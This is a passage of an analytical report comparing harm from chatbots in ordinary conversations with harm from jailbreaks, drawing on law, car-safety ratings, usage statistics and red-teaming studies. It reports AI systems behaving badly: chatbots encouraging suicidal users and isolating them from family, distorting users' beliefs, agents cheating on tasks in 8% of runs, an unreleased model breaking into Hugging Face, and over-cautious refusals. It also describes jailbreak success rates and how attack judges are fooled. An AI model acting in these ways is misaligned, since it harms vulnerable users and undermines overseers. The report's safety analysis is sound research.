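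A family suing over a chatbot might propose a design that stops discussing suicide after repeated warning signs and directs the user to a person who can help. The company could reply that ending the conversation would leave some users feeling rejected at a dangerous moment. To decide between them, a court would need evidence about how people respond to each design. The family would also have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product, which the judge in the Garcia case accepted for claims about design faults.

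European law is clearer on that last point. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and states that software is a product. Its preamble includes AI systems, even when people use them over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It comes too late for Viktoria, whose conversations took place in Poland in 2025. An older chatbot could still fall under it after a substantial modification through a software update, which counts as a new release.

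The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble limits this psychological damage to harm that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Being upset by a conversation would not qualify, but psychosis made worse by a chatbot might.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. In the European Union, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. Terms of use that forbid talking about self-harm would therefore be a weak defence by themselves. A court could still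 reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

A developer might also argue that a chatbot's reply is information, which the preamble says is not a product, giving the contents of e-books and media files as examples. An injured user might answer that the fault is in the system that produced the reply. The claimant must also prove that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume this if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The preamble mentions cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This could help families show why a chatbot gave a harmful reply, but it is less clear that it would help with the harder question of whether the person would have come to harm anyway.

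The rules may change again. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules.

### Rating a chatbot like a car

ISO 26262 does not cover chatbots, so these ratings are only an illustration. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, the severity would be S3 because the user could die.

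The exposure rating depends on whose use the engineers consider. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users appear to express suicidal thoughts. That is a share of users rather than of time, but a situation that made up 0.15% of driving time would be rated E2. For someone as unwell as Viktoria was, the dangerous situation might make up most of their use, which would be rated E4.

| Whose use | Easy to avoid harm (C1) | Usually possible (C2) | Difficult or impossible (C3) |
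|---|---|---|---|
| All users together (E2) | QM | A | B |
| One person during a crisis (E4) | B | C | D |

The same failure can therefore receive any rating from no special safety requirement to the highest level. When NHTSA assessed steering, it followed ISO's rule that a hazard takes the highest level it reaches in any situation. The same approach would favour the bottom row, because an average over all users hides the risk to those in most danger.

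Controllability is harder to judge. In one sense, the user has far more control than the driver of a swerving car, because she can close the app, no reply injures her physically, and she may have days to think or talk to someone. But *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* defines controllability by what an average driver with standard training can do "in suitable condition". A person in crisis is not in a suitable condition, and most people have had no training in recognising when a chatbot is making them worse. If the conversation deteriorates gradually, as in the experiments with simulated users, there may be no obvious moment to react.

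Car engineers have faced a similar problem with partly automated driving, in which the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, because people find it hard to stay alert when they have nothing to do. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues therefore distinguish fully engaged drivers from disengaged drivers who could not safely take over at once. An AI company could similarly distinguish users who are merely curious from those who have become delusional or dependent on the chatbot.

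Other people can also help a user avoid harm. ISO's full definition of controllability allows for "support from external measures", and Viktoria got such support when she showed the messages to her mother. A chatbot that persuades someone not to confide in their family, as Adam's parents allege ChatGPT did, takes away some of the user's control.

Assuming C3 would still be a mistake, because nobody has published the share of people who avoid serious injury after receiving a harmful reply. In ISO's guidance, C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, while C1 means that at least 99% could. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. If at least 99% of those who received a harmful reply avoided serious injury, C1 would be the right rating, even though the remaining cases were terrible. The tests with simulated users cannot supply the figure because they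 measure only what the chatbot writes.

The car scale is also a poor tool for comparing these failures with the worst jailbreaks. Its highest severity class covers any fatal injury, so an accident that kills one person gets the same S3 rating as one that kills thousands. That rarely matters for a steering fault, but it matters a great deal for a jailbreak that could help someone build a biological weapon.

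### Consent and blame

Blame is not a factor in the ASIL table. But many people feel that harm to a benign user is worse because she accepted no risk, while an adversarial user chose to take one and shares the blame for the harm. On this view, a company should prioritize the benign user even if both suffer the same injury.

This is partly reasonable, since people generally tolerate more danger for mountaineers, who choose it, than for train passengers. ISO notes in its medical-device standard that people's view of a risk depends partly on whether exposure seems involuntary and whether it seems directed at a vulnerable group. The 13-year-old in North Carolina who talked to Gemini on her school laptop has a better claim to protection than an adult who tricks a chatbot into insulting him.

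Blame usually affects who should pay and how much, but it doesn't make the injury less serious. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after he was thrown from his car, and his family blamed a defective door latch. There was evidence that he had been drinking and had not used his shoulder harness. California's supreme court held that jurors could reduce the damages to reflect his share of the fault. Accepting that result didn't require treating his death as less serious, and engineers deciding whether to redesign the latch would still have had to count the death in full.

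Blaming the user also makes little sense when that person is in crisis. It would be strange to treat a suicidal teenager's false excuse, such as Adam's, as a sign that the teenager understood and accepted the danger. The argument works best for healthy adults who jailbreak a chatbot for fun and harm only themselves.

Many of the people hurt by jailbreaks never used the chatbot. The victim of Microsoft's hypothetical scammer did not jailbreak anything or agree to any risk. If consent decides the matter, her claim is at least as strong as that of Viktoria, who chose to use ChatGPT. The scammer's guilt justifies punishing the scammer, but it does not make the victim's loss less serious.

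European product law treats third parties similarly. If someone else exploits a defect in a product, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the scam victim would probably need to rely on other laws. But a person poisoned with the help of a defective chatbot might have a claim.

Blame might affect priorities in a more practical way, because a company could reasonably give extra weight to failures that nobody else can prevent. Banks and the police can also stop a scammer, but the developer may be the only one able to notice that a private conversation is going wrong. How much weight to give depends on how well the other protections work. Arresting the culprit after a biological attack, for example, would be very little protection.

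## Whether common harm outweighs rare catastrophe

The third premise of the argument is that failures in ordinary use do more total harm than jailbreaks because they reach so many people, even if the worst jailbreak would be far worse than the worst conversation. This premise depends on the harm that each type of failure does across all users, which neither security scores nor the car industry's ratings add up.

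To compare the expected harm of the two kinds of failure, it helps to split the harm per failure in two, because many bad replies injure nobody and some injuries would have happened anyway:

ordinary use = people at risk × chance of a harmful reply × added chance of injury × severity of the injury

jailbreaks = attempts × chance that the jailbreak works × added chance of an attack × harm done by the attack

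"Added" means compared with what would have happened if the model had behaved well, so both calculations depend on events that didn't happen. The added chance from a jailbreak depends on uplift, which is how much more the attacker can do with the model's help than without it. For a distressed user, it depends on how she would have fared with a better reply.

There are reasonable estimates of how many people are at risk in ordinary use. Companies could measure how often their chatbots give harmful replies, but OpenAI has not published its rate. Nobody has measured how much these replies raise the chance of injury. For jailbreaks, companies know something about attempts and successes, but estimates of the last two factors rest largely on judgements about attacks that haven't happened.

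### How many people are exposed

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people, assuming roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
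|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The first row counts only users who gave explicit signs, but its share of messages also includes messages with implicit signs. Some people belong in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

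OpenAI warned that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. False positives can badly distort estimates of rare conditions. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users who were fine, those mistakes alone would equal about two-thirds of OpenAI's figure for suicide. A detector also misses people who hide their distress, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Many more people turn to chatbots for support without necessarily being in crisis. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that about 8.2 million young Americans use them for mental health advice. Their share of the age group rose from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier and is now close to the 19.8% who reported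 counselling from a professional. Many of these conversations may go well, but even a small failure rate would affect a large number of people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring failures in real use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for signs that Claude might distort a person's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims, so the results mostly concern benign users. Another rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe".

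The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,100). In some of these, Claude repeatedly told users that they were right about an elaborate conspiracy against them, or that they were prophets. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

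Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort reality. By the same arithmetic, a distorted belief would take hold in about 48,000. The number of people affected would be smaller, because one person can have several conversations in a day.

Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. But the automated ratings could have exaggerated the problem. They came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The severe category also includes invented information, which might do little damage. The study doesn't show how many people were injured, if any.

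The rates depend heavily on what people use a chatbot for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total. A companion chatbot would probably have a much higher overall rate than Claude. Users also gave problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations, so companies can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

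### Deaths that would have happened anyway

If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the worldwide average, there would be 80,000 suicides among them each year, or about 1,500 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. The true number depends on the users' ages and countries, but it is likely to be in the tens of thousands a year.

Some of those people will have talked to ChatGPT about dying. Their families may find the transcripts, and a few may sue. One might therefore expect a few dozen lawsuits whether chatbots cause suicides, prevent them or make no difference overall. People who are already suicidal are also more likely to raise the subject with a chatbot, so these conversations would be correlated with suicide even if the replies did no harm. And when a chatbot talks someone out of suicide, there is no death to investigate.

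The effect could still be large. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, another 800 people would die each year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, 800 fewer would. National suicide rates often change by more than that from one year to the next, so neither effect would stand out in official statistics.

Transcripts are much better evidence about individuals. They can show that a chatbot gave a particular person dangerous advice, and a psychiatrist or a jury can then consider how much that advice mattered. But the formula uses an average effect, which can't be worked out from transcripts.

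A large randomised trial could test whether a new safeguard reduces self-harm. OpenAI could give the safeguard to a random half of its users first and to the rest some months later, then compare deaths and hospital visits for self-harm in the two groups. Because chance would decide who got it early, the groups should have similar shares of people who were already suicidal. The delay would be hard to justify if OpenAI already knew that the safeguard worked and could give it to everyone at once.

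The trial would have to be enormous to detect a difference in suicides. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall would have to record about 2,800 suicides across the two groups. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow 28 million people for a year. OpenAI has far more users than that, so the harder problem would be linking accounts to medical and death records without violating people's privacy. Hospital visits for self-harm are more common than suicides, so a trial that counted those visits instead could be smaller.

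Such a trial would measure the effect of one safeguard rather than of chatbots as a whole. That number is more useful for deciding what to fix because it shows how much harm the company can prevent.

### Benefits and over-cautious replies

*Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites a survey in which 70% of users said ChatGPT was helpful and 10% said that following its guidance had harmed them. The survey covered uses from schoolwork to legal advice, and the harms could presumably range from a wasted afternoon to a serious injury. The results still suggest that benefits are common enough to matter.

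However, a bad reply is just as severe when the same system also helps other people. If ChatGPT persuades one person to see a doctor and helps another write a suicide note, OpenAI can keep the first behaviour and fix the second. The benefits matter when fixing the harmful behaviour would also remove some of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter filter would prevent 30 serious injuries a week but cut short helpful conversations with 200,000 people. If more than about one in 6,700 of them came to equally serious harm for lack of support, the filter would do more harm than good. An effect that small would be hard to notice, and an over-cautious chatbot may leave no alarming transcript for a journalist or lawyer to find.

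Precautions against violence have similar drawbacks. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent. This might stop a dangerous teenager, but it will also frustrate some who are only curious or writing a story.

### Documented misuse

Malicious people use AI to do harm, but much of that harm doesn't involve jailbreaks. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. They attributed 198 incidents (40%) to malicious use. Only 19 (4%) involved a system vulnerable to adversarial prompting, and 13 involved a failure of safety guardrails.

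Most of the malicious incidents that Li and colleagues describe used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Criminals impersonated executives to steal money, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind such images, it was built on an open-source model. People can run these models on their own computers, often with few safeguards to defeat. A fraudster who clones a voice with a tool that readily allows it is deliberately misusing AI without jailbreaking it. Counting all deliberate misuse as harm from jailbreaks would therefore greatly overstate the harm they cause.

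In the same data, most incidents hurt people who had not been using the AI system, which counts against the view that ordinary users suffer most. Li and colleagues recorded loss of life in only five incidents and self-harm in one.

Those small numbers are not reliable totals, though. The databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months of conversation. They probably contain too many sensational deepfakes and too few guardrail failures, which companies have little reason to publicise. When a report left the outcome unclear, the researchers assumed the worst plausible one, so some of the recorded harm may not have occurred.

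Some later cases are more serious. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it against about 30 targets, breaking into a small number. The model carried out much of both attacks, and the second is good evidence that jailbreaks matter outside the laboratory. Anthropic did not report any deaths from either.

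OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no baseline, so it is unclear whether this is an increase. A referral also doesn't establish that the user had jailbroken ChatGPT or hurt anyone. OpenAI plans to report regularly from early 2027, which should at least show whether referrals are rising or falling.

If only past harm counted, the claim that common harm outweighs rare catastrophe would look fairly plausible. Very many vulnerable people use chatbots, some of the alleged harms are fatal, and no publicly known jailbreak has caused mass deaths.

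### The case for putting catastrophe first

Critics can accept all of this and still rank jailbreaks higher, because the harm they fear most hasn't happened yet. One biological attack aided by a jailbroken model could kill more people than years of failures in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for harm on this scale. It defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria:

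- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be large enough to count as severe.
- The harm would be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or at the same cost with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to stop it once it had begun.

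In April 2025 the tracked capabilities were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds for the first two are the most relevant to jailbreaks.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
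| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. It warns that a model at the Critical level in biology could lead to millions of deaths.

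Harm in ordinary use could, in principle, be large enough to qualify for OpenAI's framework. If ChatGPT raised suicides among its users by 4%, about 3,200 more people would die each year. But the increase would be hard to measure before a model's release, and OpenAI could change the model while the deaths were accumulating, so this harm would probably fail at least one of the other criteria. OpenAI handles many lesser harms elsewhere and says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get enough attention, so the absence of this harm from the framework doesn't show that the company calculated the total and found it smaller. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it also requires them to come from a single incident.

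Cyberattacks have become a much less hypothetical threat since OpenAI wrote the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability would be far more dangerous than one that worked on the models of early 2025.

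Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. One reason was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. No member of the public could have jailbroken a model that OpenAI had not released. So some of the risk of a cyber catastrophe comes from models acting badly by themselves, and that part of the risk is not a reason to worry about jailbreaks.

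Critics also point out that average failure rates mean little when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a safeguard stops 99.99% of attempts, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). In practice the attempts may not be independent, and the developer may notice and close the account. But an attacker can choose the weakest point and keep testing it, while a benign user encounters failures only by chance.

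An expert may need months to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of prohibited request, but anyone can copy it once it is online. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore gives public jailbreaks more points. The developer can see a public jailbreak too, so the danger depends partly on how quickly the developer can respond.

The catastrophe argument is weaker where a jailbreak removes only one of many obstacles. Even with the model's help, someone planning a biological attack would still need materials and successful laboratory work. An attacker may also get the same help from another model. Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles, especially if the model can carry out most of the attack itself.

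### Where the ranking reverses

An example shows how likely a catastrophe must be to change the ranking. The example counts only deaths, and all its numbers are invented except OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week.

Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent gets a seriously harmful reply each week, or 6,240 replies a year. If one in 50 of those replies causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, ordinary use causes about 125 deaths a year. Suppose also that jailbreaks cause 25 deaths a year through smaller crimes. Ordinary use then causes about 100 more deaths than jailbreaks in any year without a catastrophe.

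A catastrophe adds its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The ranking reverses when

annual probability of catastrophe = (deaths from ordinary use − deaths from smaller jailbreak crimes) ÷ deaths in the catastrophe

The probability here covers only catastrophes that would not have happened without a jailbreak. For a catastrophe that kills 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the ranking reverses at a probability of 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2% a year. The right-hand column shows the results if one in five harmful replies causes a death instead of one in 50.

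| Deaths in the catastrophe | Reversal point if ordinary use causes 125 deaths a year | Reversal point if it causes 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% a year | 25% a year |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.12% |

If only one in 500 harmful replies caused a death, ordinary use would account for about 12 deaths a year. Jailbreaks would then do more harm even if they carried no risk of catastrophe. The ranking therefore depends as much on how much harm bad replies do as on how likely an attack is, and neither has been measured.

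Economic damage can be included in the same calculation if one is willing to put a price on a life. At $10 million per death, roughly the figure US government agencies use, a cyberattack that did $200 billion of damage would count as 20,000 deaths. In the first version of the example, the ranking would reverse if the probability of such an attack were 0.5% a year. A fuller calculation would also include non-fatal harm, such as a psychotic episode or a stolen pension, which could move the result in either direction.

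The safety record so far can't show whether the risk of catastrophe is above or below these thresholds. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If the annual probability of a catastrophe had been 2%, the chance of having none in that time would have been 92%. At 0.01%, it would have been 99.96%. A clean record would be likely in either case, and most of the record comes from models much less capable than Astra.

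With so little evidence, anyone can make catastrophe outweigh common harm by assuming a large enough disaster. A one in ten million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth amounts to 800 expected deaths, more than the 125 in the example. A company that accepted every such guess could neglect its distressed users indefinitely. OpenAI's requirement for a plausible causal path is a sensible protection against this. It excludes vague stories about the end of the world but easily covers a jailbreak that gets a highly capable model to attack real systems.

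A catastrophe may also deserve more weight than its expected deaths alone would give it. A company can learn from harmful conversations and improve its chatbot, as OpenAI has done, but an epidemic may spread beyond anyone's control before the developer can fix the jailbreak that enabled it. On the other hand, people are being harmed in ordinary use now, and the company can often see from its own records what went wrong.

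The totals are also little help in ranking individual jailbreaks, which companies have to fix one at a time. Suppose testers find 500 jailbreaks in a year and only ten unlock dangerous biological knowledge. If those ten together create a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills a million people, they account for 1,000 expected deaths, or 100 each. Suppose too that the 125 deaths from ordinary use come from 20 separate flaws, or about six deaths per flaw. The ten dangerous jailbreaks should then rank above every flaw in ordinary use. But the other 490 jailbreaks, which together account for 25 deaths, should rank well below the flaw that leads a chatbot to help a suicidal person write a farewell note.

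## What red teams are asked to look for

A company can rank only the failures it knows about, and it learns of many of them from red teams. If nobody asks those teams to examine ordinary conversations, a failure that harms distressed users may never be listed for fixing. Under current practice, a company could therefore rank such failures too low even if its managers care about them.

### From instructions to findings

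Planners of a red-team exercise have to choose a goal, an imagined user, a set of attempts and a rule for success. Suppose two teams test the chatbot that helped Dana, the invented choir member, give up her only social evening.

| | Attack exercise | Conversation exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get instructions for a crime | Find out whether the chatbot leaves lonely users more isolated |
| Imagined user | Someone who will say anything to get the instructions | Someone like Dana |
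| Attempts | 1,000 single messages | 50 conversations, each covering several weeks |
| Success | The chatbot does not refuse | A person who reads the whole conversation thinks the user is worse off |

The attack team could send a million messages without finding Dana's problem. It has no reason to ask for a polite note to a choir leader, and a chatbot that writes one has done nothing wrong under the team's rule. Any one of the four choices would be enough for the team to miss the failure.

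Published red-teaming work mostly resembles the attack exercise. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Only three had developed methods for conversations longer than one exchange. Most had no particular users in mind, so they did not consider whether teenagers or older people might face different risks. The interviewees tended to value new ways of breaking a model. Part of the explanation is that single messages are cheap to send and score. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for people to read.

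Twenty-two interviews can't establish what the largest companies do internally. Microsoft's threat model includes benign users, and OpenAI has worked with clinicians to test ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Many researchers also use the term "red teaming" only for attacks and would call a test like Peart and colleagues' pasta conversation an evaluation. The red-teaming literature therefore makes ordinary use look more neglected than it is. But the safety tests that could have blocked OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users.

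Public scoreboards are similarly mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and answering harmless ones. Dana's requests were all harmless, so a model that answered them all would do well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives equal prominence to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons and to a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which needs no attacker. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs in that test, while single jailbreak attempts against it succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones.

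### How the wording changes the results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a red team's findings depend on its instructions. The researchers first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some told testers simply to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into categories.

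The experiment used instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations that included Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

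| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | More specific | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Against the same models, a team given the middle version of the instructions on psychological harm would have reported about 30% fewer successes than a team given the most specific version. For physical harm, more detail made the attacks less successful. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger triggers refusals in well-guarded models. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%).

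On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of an attack succeeding by a factor of about 1.24, while changing the model shifted them by 1.31. A report that a chatbot rarely causes psychological harm may therefore depend almost as much on what the testers looked for as on the chatbot. Feffer and colleagues write that a red-teaming exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

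The effects are clear but modest. The four features of the instructions that the researchers analysed explained only about 6% of the variation in their statistical model. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm, because they come from comparing just five original texts that differed in many other ways. A language model acted as the red team, so people might respond differently to the same wording, although the main patterns held when a more advanced model wrote the attacks.

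A bigger limitation is that every attempt was an attack. The researchers' first prompts failed as written, so they used software to refine them. The experiment can't show how many ordinary failures a team misses when its instructions mention only attackers. It does make it more plausible that the team misses many, because even small changes in wording altered what the attackers found.

The choice of testers matters too. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, where many employers and others regard such graduates as inferior. The participants used their experience of discrimination to draw out biased replies, but the work caused them stress. The researchers had turned away seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma to protect them. A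 similar rule would make sense for tests about suicide, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about such conversations.

Invented users avoid that problem but may be less realistic. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes software that rewrites test prompts in the voices of different characters. One practitioner who tried it noticed that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members. A simulated suicidal teenager might be unconvincing in the same way.

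### What counts as a successful attack

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to an existing model.

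To see whether this matters, the researchers gave the same replies to eight automated judges. The replies came from two kinds of attack on two small Llama models, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Wan also labelled the 1,040 replies from one of the attacks by hand, and the table shows the results for that attack.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
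|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria and a yes-or-no answer | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

OpenAI's tool made Llama 3 look about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier made it look less than half as vulnerable. Wan found little difference between the two models. OpenAI's tool read each reply without the request, and it flagged dozens of refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. It also had no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories. The judges agreed on most replies, but they disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that Wan identified.

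Checking replies against the list of 37 refusal phrases, as 14 of the 76 papers did, would be a particularly bad way to judge conversations with distressed people. Any reply that contains "I'm sorry" counts as a refusal, so a chatbot could tell a suicidal user "I'm sorry you're going through this", help with a farewell note, and pass. It would fail if it warmly urged the user to ring a friend but used none of the listed phrases.

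Wan and colleagues distinguish between following a harmful instruction and producing something that could cause harm. For a request about weapons, the two usually go together. But Adam Raine had not asked ChatGPT for anything forbidden when it allegedly advised him not to leave a sign of his plans. A judge that checks only whether the model obeyed a harmful instruction would have nothing to assess in that case.

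The experiment used old models, one set of English prompts and one person's labels, so its percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The review covered academic papers that the researchers found in June 2025, and company tests may be better. The choice of judge does not always change the conclusion, since the other attack, which altered the model itself, succeeded far more often under all eight judges.

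### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests the same requests with and without a jailbreak. Its "resilience gap" is the difference:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to the same requests with a jailbreak

If a model replies safely 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack, MLCommons explains, the gap is 20 percentage points.

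*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight publicly downloadable models with 264 requests covering 11 hazards, including suicide and self-harm. On average, the models replied safely to 88.92% of the plain requests and 81.35% of the jailbreak versions, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreak versions than to the plain requests, perhaps because they recognised the style of a jailbreak or did not understand the disguised request.

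The pilot version, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, found an average gap of 19.81 points across 39 models, 35 of which received a lower grade under attack. The smaller gap in the new version is not evidence of progress, because MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

In the new results, the models also gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests, which involved no jailbreak. That is more than half the 18.65% rate under attack. The gap between the two rates doesn't measure how often models fail without an attack, since a model that replied unsafely 40% of the time in both conditions would have a gap of zero. MLCommons avoids this problem by also grading each condition separately.

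MLCommons contrasts AI systems "used as intended" with systems under attack, but its plain requests are still hazardous, so neither category covers ordinary conversation. The scoring is more promising because the judge marks a reply as unsafe if it gives practical help with most of the hazards or treats the harm as acceptable. A reply that encouraged Viktoria's plan would therefore fail even if it contained no instructions.

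But the benchmark uses single exchanges with no history, so it can't detect replies that get worse over ten turns, as they did in the audit of nine chatbots, or a model that overlooks signs of distress spread across a conversation. A model's score on single messages also doesn't reliably predict how it handles longer attacks. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), success rates for single-message and multi-message attacks on the same model differed by as much as 55 points, and which type succeeded more often varied by model. Cisco sells AI security products, and its long conversations were all attacks, so the figures show that length matters but not how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

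### How simple real attacks are

In 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, Giovanni Apruzzese and co-authors argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that academics were studying the wrong attacks. Researchers used elaborate mathematics to fool machine-learning systems, while criminals got past phishing detectors and similar defences with simple tricks.

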